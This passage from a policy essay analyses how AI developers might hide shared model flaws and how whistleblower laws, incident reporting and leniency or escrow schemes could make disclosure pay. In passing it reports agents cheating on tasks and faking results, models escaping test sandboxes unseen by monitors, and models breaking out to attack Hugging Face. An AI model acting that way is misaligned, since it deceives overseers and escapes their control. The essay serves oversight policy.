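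Whistleblower protection in European law also still depends on a breach of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Until a rule applies, an employee has little basis for reporting a company for breaking it. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a risk from a model that a company uses only internally.

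The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would fill the largest gap in American law by protecting employees who warn about serious dangers, even if those dangers break no law. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version had become law by late August, and neither appears to have since.

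Insiders may also influence legislation by resigning. Citing Semafor, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators were negotiating a wider AI safety bill in September, largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic.

Much of the detailed commentary on these laws comes from advocates. Koch, who co-wrote both the article on Congress and the European guide, founded AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and advised on the EU tool.

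### Secrets, false alarms and missing records

An employee who exposes a flaw in an AI model might also reveal trade secrets about how the model works. The laws reduce this risk mainly by limiting who may receive a report. California protects reports to officials and managers, and the European directive allows people to disclose a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. The Hyundai case suggests that a confidential report can be enough, since a regulator acted on the quality-control report that Kim brought to it.

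This safeguard works only if the authority can act. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is legal, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. A warning could therefore protect the developer's secrets without leading to any action on the danger.

Employees might also raise false alarms, especially if they could earn millions. The best evidence against this is in an earlier version of the fraud study, where Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards affected the detection of fraud against the government without increasing frivolous lawsuits. But claiming such a reward requires filing a case in court, usually with a lawyer, which discourages weak claims. An anonymous online form is much easier to use, and the danger from an AI model is harder to judge than a false invoice.

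AIWI partly addresses this problem with a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions before deciding whether to report anything. Insiders don't have to reveal confidential information to use it. A mistaken employee could then find out privately that the concern was unfounded before making an accusation that could damage several companies.

The most difficult objection is that companies will write less down. Kim's case gives them a reason, because it began with an internal report. Legal scholars have warned that fear of lawsuits can have the same effect, but no one seems to have directly measured whether whistleblower laws lead companies to keep fewer records.

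AI developers would struggle to work without records. They need test logs to improve their models, and Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts for break-ins because it had kept them. A cautious company is more likely to keep the logs and stop writing memos about what they mean. A whistleblower would then have evidence that only a specialist could interpret, and the company could more easily claim that nobody had understood it.

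## Reporting to a regulator

A regulator that receives reports from several AI developers can see whether they have all found the same flaw, which none of them can learn alone. It can then warn everyone at once without revealing who reported first. But American laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt, whereas pilots and nuclear operators have reported near misses for decades.

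### From one report to a general warning

A reporting system has seven steps, and a shared failure mode can drop out of sight at any of them:

1. An event or finding triggers the duty to report.
2. The company files its report before a deadline.
3. The report describes what happened and, ideally, why.
4. The regulator decides who else may read it.
5. Staff compare it with reports from other companies.
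6. If the flaw looks common, the regulator notifies the other companies that may have it.
7. The regulator publishes what customers and researchers need to know.

A regulator that waits for a second report before acting will miss many shared flaws. Suppose five developers' models have the same flaw, and each developer has an independent 0.3 chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least two reports is 47%, but the chance of at least one is 83%. A regulator that responds to the first report by asking the other four developers to run the same test would catch far more shared flaws, provided the developers test properly and answer honestly.

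A single notice can cover the last two steps. In November 2026 the software coordinator CERT/CC published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 2026), which describes a flaw in how several vendors' programs handle file names on Apple computers. A notice like this draws attention to the flaw more than to any one vendor.

The fourth step involves a trade-off, because confidentiality encourages companies to report but limits what the public hears. In the game between A and B, each company expects to lose 6 if both stay silent. Suppose A can report to a regulator at a cost of 1, and the regulator publishes a share r of the flaws it hears about, without naming the reporter. If it publishes, A bears the common loss of 10. If it doesn't, outsiders still have a 0.2 chance of exposing the flaw, but A has told the regulator and so escapes the cover-up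 penalty. A's expected loss is

1 + 10r + (1 − r) × 0.2 × 10 = 3 + 8r.

This is below 6 only if r is below 0.375, so a voluntary system that published more than 37.5% of flaws would receive no reports from a company like A. A legal duty to report can raise that limit, but only if the consequences of breaching the duty are severe enough.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve some duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice specifies details such as deadlines. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and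 the EU's act and code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | The same four kinds | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code also lists serious security breaches |
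| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must a developer report a flaw that has harmed no one? | Only the fourth kind | Only the fourth kind | Generally not as an incident |

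Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required reports of some events that hurt nobody, such as a critical failure of a model's controls, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 replaced that definition of an incident with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes other provisions, such as the reporting deadline, as a marked departure from the California law. New York's 72 hours can start when a developer has learned enough to suspect an incident, so a company can't postpone the deadline simply by not concluding that one occurred.

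Neither state's reporting form is well suited to matching reports from different developers. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't ask for a cause, or whether other developers' models might behave the same way. Two companies could describe the same flaw so differently that nobody would connect their reports, much as drug companies recorded suicidal behaviour under different labels.

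The laws also stop short of the sixth step, since neither sets up a way to warn other developers. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's may pass one to other government bodies. Both states exempt reports from public-records requests, and the public will get only anonymous, aggregated information once a year. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's a year later. No official count of reports received appears to be public yet in either state or in the EU, so it is impossible to say how well any of these duties work.

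California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

### Flaws that have harmed no one

Most of the shared failure modes known so far would not trigger a report. Agents that cheat on office tasks rarely injure anyone. AISI found that newer models could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor, but both state laws exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it. The mistake that let graders see models' reasoning was a training error rather than an incident.

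The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a harder case. It caused no known injury, so it would have to be reported in California only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that breaking out through an unknown software vulnerability isn't deception. It is therefore unclear whether the law, which is meant to reveal early signs of danger, requires developers to report one of the clearest signs so far.

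Officials may learn of some of these flaws in other ways. Large developers must send California summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers that follow the EU's code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and their incident reports should include any related near misses. If several of these documents described models that evade monitoring, an attentive official could notice that the developers share a problem. But summaries can omit the detail needed to notice this, and documents about catastrophic risk may not cover a model's tendency to cheat.

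The Frontier Model Forum argues against greatly expanding mandatory reporting. It thinks voluntary sharing is better suited to near misses and early warnings, because loosely defined duties would bury serious reports among trivial ones. It also wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis. The concern about deadlines is easier to meet, since both states let developers amend a report after filing it.

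The worry about volume is reasonable if developers have to report every event. A company whose agents completed a million tasks a day and cheated on 1% of them would have to report 10,000 events a day. But it could report the tendency once, with its measured rate, and update the report when the rate changed. The Forum's preferred alternative leaves a gap, because its members' agreement doesn't require them to tell a regulator or the public what they have shared with one another.

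Two federal bills would cover more flaws. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three House Republicans and three Democrats, would send reports to a new official in the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts both theft of a model's weights and loss of control as incidents, without mentioning death or injury. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, and the deadline is 72 hours. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on July 23. The other bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Neither bill would clearly cover an agent that fakes its results.

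Congress could also remove the state duties. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill does not appear to have passed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law that includes incident reporting, so developers may soon have to satisfy several definitions. A single federal office would make matching simpler, but only if Congress replaced the state duties with a federal duty at least as broad.

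### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to work with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to form a voluntary clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. It covers flaws that AI models find in other programs, and probably vulnerabilities in an AI company's own servers, but the order does not mention jailbreaks, cheating or any other flaw in how a model behaves.

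The clearinghouse started in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities, and listed the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA as participants. It also mentioned open-source software groups and infrastructure companies but didn't name any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to take part. It adds that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them, and that the government had not said which agency would run it day to day.

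Outsiders can't yet tell whether Gold Eagle's periods of secrecy will be proper embargoes. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), lists questions the announcement left open, including how long findings will stay among the participants, whether a software company may warn customers outside the programme, and whether anyone must commit to writing or installing a patch. These closely match three of the four conditions that separate an embargo from concealment. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

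The same order may give officials another way to notice shared flaws. It called for a voluntary arrangement that would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Someone who tests several companies' models can spot a common weakness without waiting for a report. But the order limits the official benchmark to cyber capabilities. It also makes the process classified, so the public might never hear about a weakness the testers found.

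### What pilots report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

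The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

NASA's analysts read each report and may contact the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and send the reporter back the part of the form with their name on it, so NASA keeps no record of who reported. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. NASA also puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

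The immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot:

- filed a report within ten days
- broke the rule by accident, not deliberately
- committed no crime and was not in an accident
- had no other violation in the previous five years

The FAA may also act on evidence from other sources. A pilot therefore can't escape punishment for recklessness by filing a report, but risks little by describing an honest mistake that nobody else noticed.

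NASA's system offers confidentiality for events that did not end in an accident, while California's SB 53 requires reports mainly of events that ended in harm. For shared flaws, reports of near misses are more useful because other companies can learn from them before anyone dies.

It is hard to measure how many lives the reports have saved. The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and an alliance of the FAA and the aviation industry credits much of that fall to its joint safety work, which draws on several kinds of safety data. But better cockpit warning systems and training contributed to the decline, and there is no equivalent industry without confidential reports to compare it with. NASA also warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them.

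Aviation's anonymity would be hard to reproduce in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people can file an aviation report, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual model or training method could identify the developer even with the name removed. The aviation system also protects individuals rather than airlines. Its closest AI equivalent would be a reporting channel for engineers. They have some protection when they report dangers, but no promise of leniency for their own mistakes.

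### Three Mile Island and the operators' inspectors

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania also followed a similar failure in Ohio. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Confusing instruments led the operators to turn off emergency cooling too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island 18 months later. About half of that reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which knew about the Ohio event, for failing to learn from it systematically.

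The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. One accident might turn the public against all nuclear plants, so even competitors and strangers had reason to pay to inspect one another. INPO's founding chairman described each operator as a hostage of every other. Teams that include engineers from other companies spend about two weeks at each plant, usually every two years, and INPO grades the plant on what they find. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer uses them when setting premiums. INPO also collects reports of unusual events and sends the lessons to every plant.

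James Ellis, then INPO's head, testified in 2010 that a typical American reactor had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. That is a large improvement, and plants can't easily fake their shutdown counts. But INPO wasn't the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed.

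Peer review also needed the backing of a regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's leaders left the following year. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, that the threat of NRC action gave the institute much of its influence.

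A regulator can also use one company's discovery to check other companies, as the NRC did in 2001. Early that year, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. In August the NRC asked every operator of a similar reactor how vulnerable its own tubes were and when it had inspected them. The owner of Davis-Besse, one of the plants at highest risk, persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February 2002. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the reactor's pressure. The owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million.

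The notice led to the discovery, so asking everyone was worthwhile. But a regulator that relies on written answers can get dishonest ones, and INPO's private inspections had not exposed the damage either.

AI developers have a weaker reason to help one another than nuclear operators had. Most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so one could help another run its plant better without losing customers. OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers. To help one another, developers would also have to believe that one company's disaster could shut them all down. The Fable 5 suspension gave them reason to doubt this, because the government restricted only Anthropic.

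### When the regulator is the weak point

Collecting reports doesn't help if nobody studies them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and much closer in 85 of those cases. The evidence was already in the world's best-known system for learning from near misses, but the FAA had not acted on it.

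AI regulators could easily repeat this. The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, and on this point its members and the public have the same interest. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but lets it ignore reports from the public. The office, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, would need staff who can tell whether two descriptions of a model's behaviour refer to the same flaw.

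A regulator can also study the reports without disclosing the pattern it finds, as the FDA did for years with millions of reports on medical devices. The state laws allow something similar. If California learned that four developers' models had deceived them in the same way, it could describe the pattern in its annual summary without naming the developers, but the law would also let it publish only that four incidents had occurred.

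Fear of punishment can keep developers from reporting at all. SB 53 offers no leniency for prompt reporting, and exempting reports from public-records requests doesn't alone keep them out of a lawsuit. One California office receives the reports and the attorney general seeks fines, but that office may send the reports to the attorney general or to the federal government, which can restrict a model. By contrast, NASA could reassure pilots who reported to it because it returned their names before the FAA could ask for them.

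## Making disclosure the stable outcome

Developers will report shared flaws reliably only if they lose less by reporting than by staying silent. In the original game between A and B, each company expects to lose 6 if both stay silent, but a company that discloses alone loses 16. Rules that make disclosure stable have to close this gap of 10.

Let p be the chance of exposure (0.2), c the common loss (10), m the first-discloser penalty (6), F the cover-up penalty (20) and R a reward for the first company to disclose (zero so far). Joint silence stops being stable when

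p(c + F) > c + m − R.

The left side is a company's expected loss from joint silence, and the right side is its loss from disclosing first. The table shows how much each factor would have to change if the others stayed the same.

| Lever | Now | Needed to end joint silence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | 0.2 | Above 0.53 |
| Cover-up penalty | 20 | Above 70 |
| Reward for disclosing first | 0 | Above 10 |
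| First-discloser penalty | 6 | Not enough alone, even at zero |

The first three are large changes. Treating all affected companies equally would eliminate the first-discloser penalty, but would lower the exposure threshold only to one third. But smaller changes can work together. Suppose the chance of exposure rises to 0.3, the cover-up penalty rises to 30, and the companies receive equal treatment.

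| Changes made | Loss from joint silence | Loss from speaking first | Is silence still stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and penalty | 12 | 16 | Yes |
| Exposure and equal treatment | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Penalty and equal treatment | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| All three | 12 | 10 | No |

With all three changes, a company that stayed silent after its rival disclosed would expect to lose 22, so disclosing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, but with any numbers the chance of exposure multiplies the cover-up penalty, so raising either one makes the other more effective.

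### More exposure

Governments and developers can make concealed failures more likely to come to light by making outside testing safer and better paid. Researchers who probe a model for harmful answers usually break the developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the legal protections developers offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Their proposed clearinghouse would pay researchers from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers had found in each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

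For jailbreaks, exposure may already be likely. One of the two authors took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. A developer could hardly expect to keep such a weakness secret for long. Failures that appear only when a company uses a model internally are much harder for outsiders to find.

Outside testers may also find the flaw without being able to prove that the companies concealed it. Suppose they have a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw, but can prove only half the time that the companies already knew. Each company's expected loss from silence is then 0.6 × (10 + 10) = 12, less than the 16 it would lose by speaking first. The chance of finding the flaw would have to exceed 0.8 for silence to be the worse choice. Outside testing therefore needs to be combined with records of when companies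 learned of a flaw, such as the awareness dates that researchers have proposed for car recalls.

### A larger cover-up penalty

If the common loss were $1 billion, the cover-up penalty by itself would have to exceed $7 billion to end joint silence. Even the EU's maximum fine, $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, is less than a tenth of that. Lawsuits and lost trust would have to cost that developer more than $6.4 billion to make up the difference. Raising the chance of exposure to 0.4 would lower the penalty needed to just over $3 billion.

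A larger penalty can also discourage disclosure once companies have begun to stay silent. The original game assumes that a company that comes forward pays nothing for its earlier silence. If A has known of the flaw for a year and must pay the full cover-up penalty when it admits this, it loses 10 + 6 + 20 = 36 by being the only one to disclose. That is more than the 30 it would lose if outsiders were certain to expose it, so A would stay silent however likely exposure was. Anyone who raises the penalty therefore also has to decide how much of it should apply to a company that discloses late.

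### Cheaper confessions

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analysed self-reporting of harmful acts that an authority detects only some of the time, such as breaches of environmental or safety rules. They found that self-reporting saves the authority money, because it doesn't have to detect those who report, and reduces offenders' risk, because the penalty for those who report is certain.

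Suppose a company that hides a flaw has a one in five chance of being caught and fined 20. Its expected fine is 4. If the authority fines companies that report themselves slightly less than 4, reporting is cheaper than staying silent. The expected fine for the offence is still nearly 4, so deterrence hardly changes.

This works for shared flaws only if the report stays confidential. A company that reports privately pays the reduced fine, plus an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the chance that outsiders reveal the flaw anyway. Staying silent costs 6, so reporting is better if the fine is below 4. But if the regulator publishes the report and names only A, A loses 16 before any fine, and the regulator would have to pay A more than 10 to make confessing worthwhile. If the regulator named both companies, it would still have to pay A more than 4. Most of the cost of public disclosure comes from lost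 customers and new rules, and the regulator can't waive the loss of customers as it can a fine.

### Leniency for cartels

Many competition authorities go further than reducing fines and let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment altogether, while still fining the others. This makes each member worry that another will confess first.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of American cartel cases to test whether leniency works. The pattern was consistent with leniency helping to detect cartels and deter new ones. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can count the cartels that were never found. A similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced its leniency programme in 1996.

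Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), pairs of students played competing companies over many periods. Each player earned 100 per period at the competitive price and 180 at the best joint price. Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. In every version except the one with no antitrust law, they then faced a 10% chance each period of being detected and fined 200, and either could report the cartel.

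Under "fines", a player who reported still paid the full fine. Under "leniency", a player who reported alone paid nothing, and under "rewards" that player also received the partner's fine.

| Rule | Share of periods with a cartel | Share of cartels that a member reported |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 96.1% | Reporting not possible |
| Fines | 58.3% | 9.2% |
| Leniency | 26.4% | 50.7% |
| Rewards | 23.0% | 93.7% |

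Leniency cut the presence of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone and made players slower to form a new cartel after a conviction. But the cartels that survived were more stable, and average prices were no lower than with no law. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level.

With fines but no leniency, players reported the cartel in 29% of cases where their partner undercut the agreed price, accepting a fine to punish the cheat. The threat of such reports seems to have helped cartels keep prices up. Rival developers could use the same threat to enforce an agreement to stay silent.

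*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) tested whether players were deterred by fear of the authority or of each other. The fine was set at 1,000 and the authority's chance of detecting a cartel at zero, so only a partner's report could lead to a fine. With leniency, the rate of attempts to form a cartel was nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no law and 25.8 points lower than with fines alone. Raising the probability of detection to 2% lowered the rate by 16 points with fines alone but by only 2.9 points with leniency, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

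The size of the fine mattered more than its expected value. A fine of 1,000 with a 2% chance of detection and a fine of 200 with a 10% chance both have an expected cost of 20 per period, but with leniency the larger fine reduced attempts by 9.3 points more. If this holds outside the laboratory, an authority with few investigators could still deter collusion by combining leniency with heavy fines.

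Some of the deterrence probably came from a tendency to obey rules, not fear of betrayal. Even with fines alone and no chance of detection by the authority, participants tried to collude much less often than they did with no law. The instructions for the version with no law never described collusion as illegal, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a leniency race needs

Leniency would affect A and B mainly by weakening their trust in each other's silence. If B can report first and hand over proof that A also knew, A's loss from having stayed silent rises from 17 to 27. A then does better to disclose once it sees more than a 0.37 chance that B will, down from 0.59. But if two companies that report together each pay half the cover-up penalty, as in the laboratory, the threshold goes back up to 0.59.

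Cartels have three features that make this race possible, and silence about an AI flaw may lack all of them.

- **A punishable offence.** An offer of immunity is worthless to a company that faces no punishment. No law requires developers to disclose most of the shared failure modes known so far, so staying silent about them is usually legal.
- **Evidence against the others.** Cartel members talk to one another, so each can prove what the others did. In parallel silence, A may have good reason to think that B found the flaw but no document to show it.
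- **A profit from betrayal.** In the laboratory, a player who undercut the best joint price could earn 296 instead of 180, and leniency removed the fine for doing so. A developer that discloses a shared flaw usually has no such profit to take.

Leniency works better when developers have agreed to hide a flaw than when each has kept quiet independently. Developers who had agreed would have messages to hand over and possibly an antitrust offence to confess, as Daimler did in the diesel case. For leniency to work on developers who kept quiet without an agreement, legislators would have to make it an offence to withhold a serious known flaw from a regulator.

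Even then, companies might adapt by hiding less. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, models companies that can collude a little or a lot, where more collusion brings higher profits but also a higher risk of detection. If the companies are patient enough, leniency has no effect or even increases collusion. A developer could similarly choose how much to hide, for example by admitting that its agents sometimes cheat but not saying how often.

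### Paying the first to speak

A reward above 10 would end the silence without the need for a punishable offence. However, A loses 16 by disclosing alone, so a reward above 16 would leave A better off than if its model had never had the flaw, and A might then take less care to avoid flaws. A reward between 10 and 16 avoids both problems, but in practice nobody would know these losses precisely enough to be sure of setting the reward in that range.

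In the laboratory, rewards led some players to game the rules. The few cartels that formed were mostly attempts to collect the reward at the partner's expense. These cartels did little harm because the players revealed them at once. But a developer that released a flawed model in order to confess later would expose its users to the flaw in the meantime.

Rewards for disclosure also need a source of funding. In the experiments, each reward came from the partner's fine. In the game, if A discloses and B stays silent, B's expected penalty is 10, which is only just enough to close the gap if A receives all of it. But B does better by disclosing soon after A, and if the regulator then spares B, there is no fine to give A. A government could use public funds instead, though voters may object to paying a rich company for admitting that its product is dangerous. Rewards for warnings can also speed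 up rivals' research, as Ding shows.

### Equal treatment and sealed reports

A regulator can remove most of the penalty for being the first to disclose a flaw by testing every developer's model for it and publishing all the results on the same day. The class-wide warning on antidepressants is a precedent for equal treatment, but it is not evidence that equal treatment leads to earlier reports.

Publishing information about a whole market can also change what companies build. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, studied the US medical device markets affected when the FDA released its hidden injury and malfunction reports. Innovation rates fell by 17%, mainly because companies reacted to what they learned about competitors' products, and less because they could no longer hide their own reports. If companies dropped designs that would have hurt patients,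 the decline was partly a benefit. A similar response among AI developers could slow the development of useful products as well as dangerous ones.

Treating every company alike, as the antidepressant warning did, gives the safest company no reward for proving that it is safer. Publishing each model's failure rate would reward that company, but it would also restore some of the penalty for companies with bad rates.

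An information escrow also removes the first-discloser penalty. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed them in 2012 for people afraid to speak first, such as victims of sexual harassment. A trusted intermediary holds a sealed complaint and forwards it only if someone else files a complaint against the same person. In an escrow for AI, developers would file sealed reports about flaws, and the intermediary would open them when a second developer reported the same flaw.

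Suppose the common loss is 4. Under joint silence each company expects to lose 0.2 × (4 + 20) = 4.8, and if both disclose, each loses 4. Both would prefer joint disclosure, but a company that disclosed alone would lose 10. An escrow removes that risk, so A can file without trusting B to do the same. If B files too, A loses 4 instead of 4.8, and if B doesn't, the report stays sealed and nothing changes.

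The escrow leaves the common loss in place, however. If both companies file, each loses c, and if neither does, each expects to lose 0.2(c + 20). Filing is better only if c is below 5, so neither company would file in the original game, where c is 10. If the chance of exposure is 0.3 and the cover-up penalty is 30, the limit rises to about 12.9 and both companies would file.

In the original game, encouraging companies to file by promising that a sealed report protects them from the cover-up penalty would backfire. If A alone files, its expected loss falls from 6 to 2, because it now risks only the common loss. But if B also files, the reports open and both lose 10, so B prefers not to file and to keep its expected loss of 6. In the stable outcome, one company files, the other doesn't, and the public hears nothing. Opening unmatched reports after a fixed time would stop A from using the escrow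 to gain protection without disclosure, but A would then have less reason to file.

Matching is also harder for AI flaws than for complaints about a named person, since developers may describe the same flaw in different words. An intermediary with a loose standard could open reports about two unrelated problems, and one with a strict standard might never find a match.

### The incentive not to look

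Every measure so far affects only a company that knows about the flaw. A company that has never tested for it has nothing to conceal, so it can't owe a cover-up penalty. In the original game, its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 6 for a company that knows and stays silent.

The combined reforms raise the advantage of not looking from 4 to 7, because a company that finds the flaw now discloses it and loses 10, while one that didn't look expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3. If testing leads to a fix that lowers the common loss to 4, a company that finds, fixes and discloses the flaw loses only 1 more than one that didn't look. The temptation not to look is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

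*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses the general form of this problem. In its model, a company doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and hides bad ones, and customers can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has tested. Mandatory disclosure makes testing worth less to the company, because it must publish bad results too.

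Suppose a test costs 2 and is equally likely to bring good news worth 5 in extra sales or bad news that would cost 5 in lost sales. If customers infer nothing from silence, a company that may hide bad news expects to gain 2.5 from the result, so it tests, while a company that must publish either result expects to gain nothing, so it doesn't. A duty to disclose would then leave customers with less information.

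In this model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing a duty to disclose discourages. But under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. Strict liability would work less well for AI if victims couldn't trace their losses to a model, or if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay.

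*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds a similar trade-off when a regulator may catch and fine a company that conceals its findings. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but discourages companies from searching for information.

Both results come from models, and neither directly covers a shared flaw. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each company makes a different product, because otherwise one company's findings would also affect the others. With a shared failure mode, one developer would pay for the test and another would learn the result for free, so testing could fall further. A 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte, which Ding cites on how disclosure rules affect testing, considers correlated product risks.

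The natural response is to require the tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate. In the game, the cover-up penalty could also apply to companies that skip a required test. After the combined reforms, a company that didn't look for the flaw would lose 0.3 × (10 + 30) = 12, more than the 10 it loses by finding the flaw and disclosing it.

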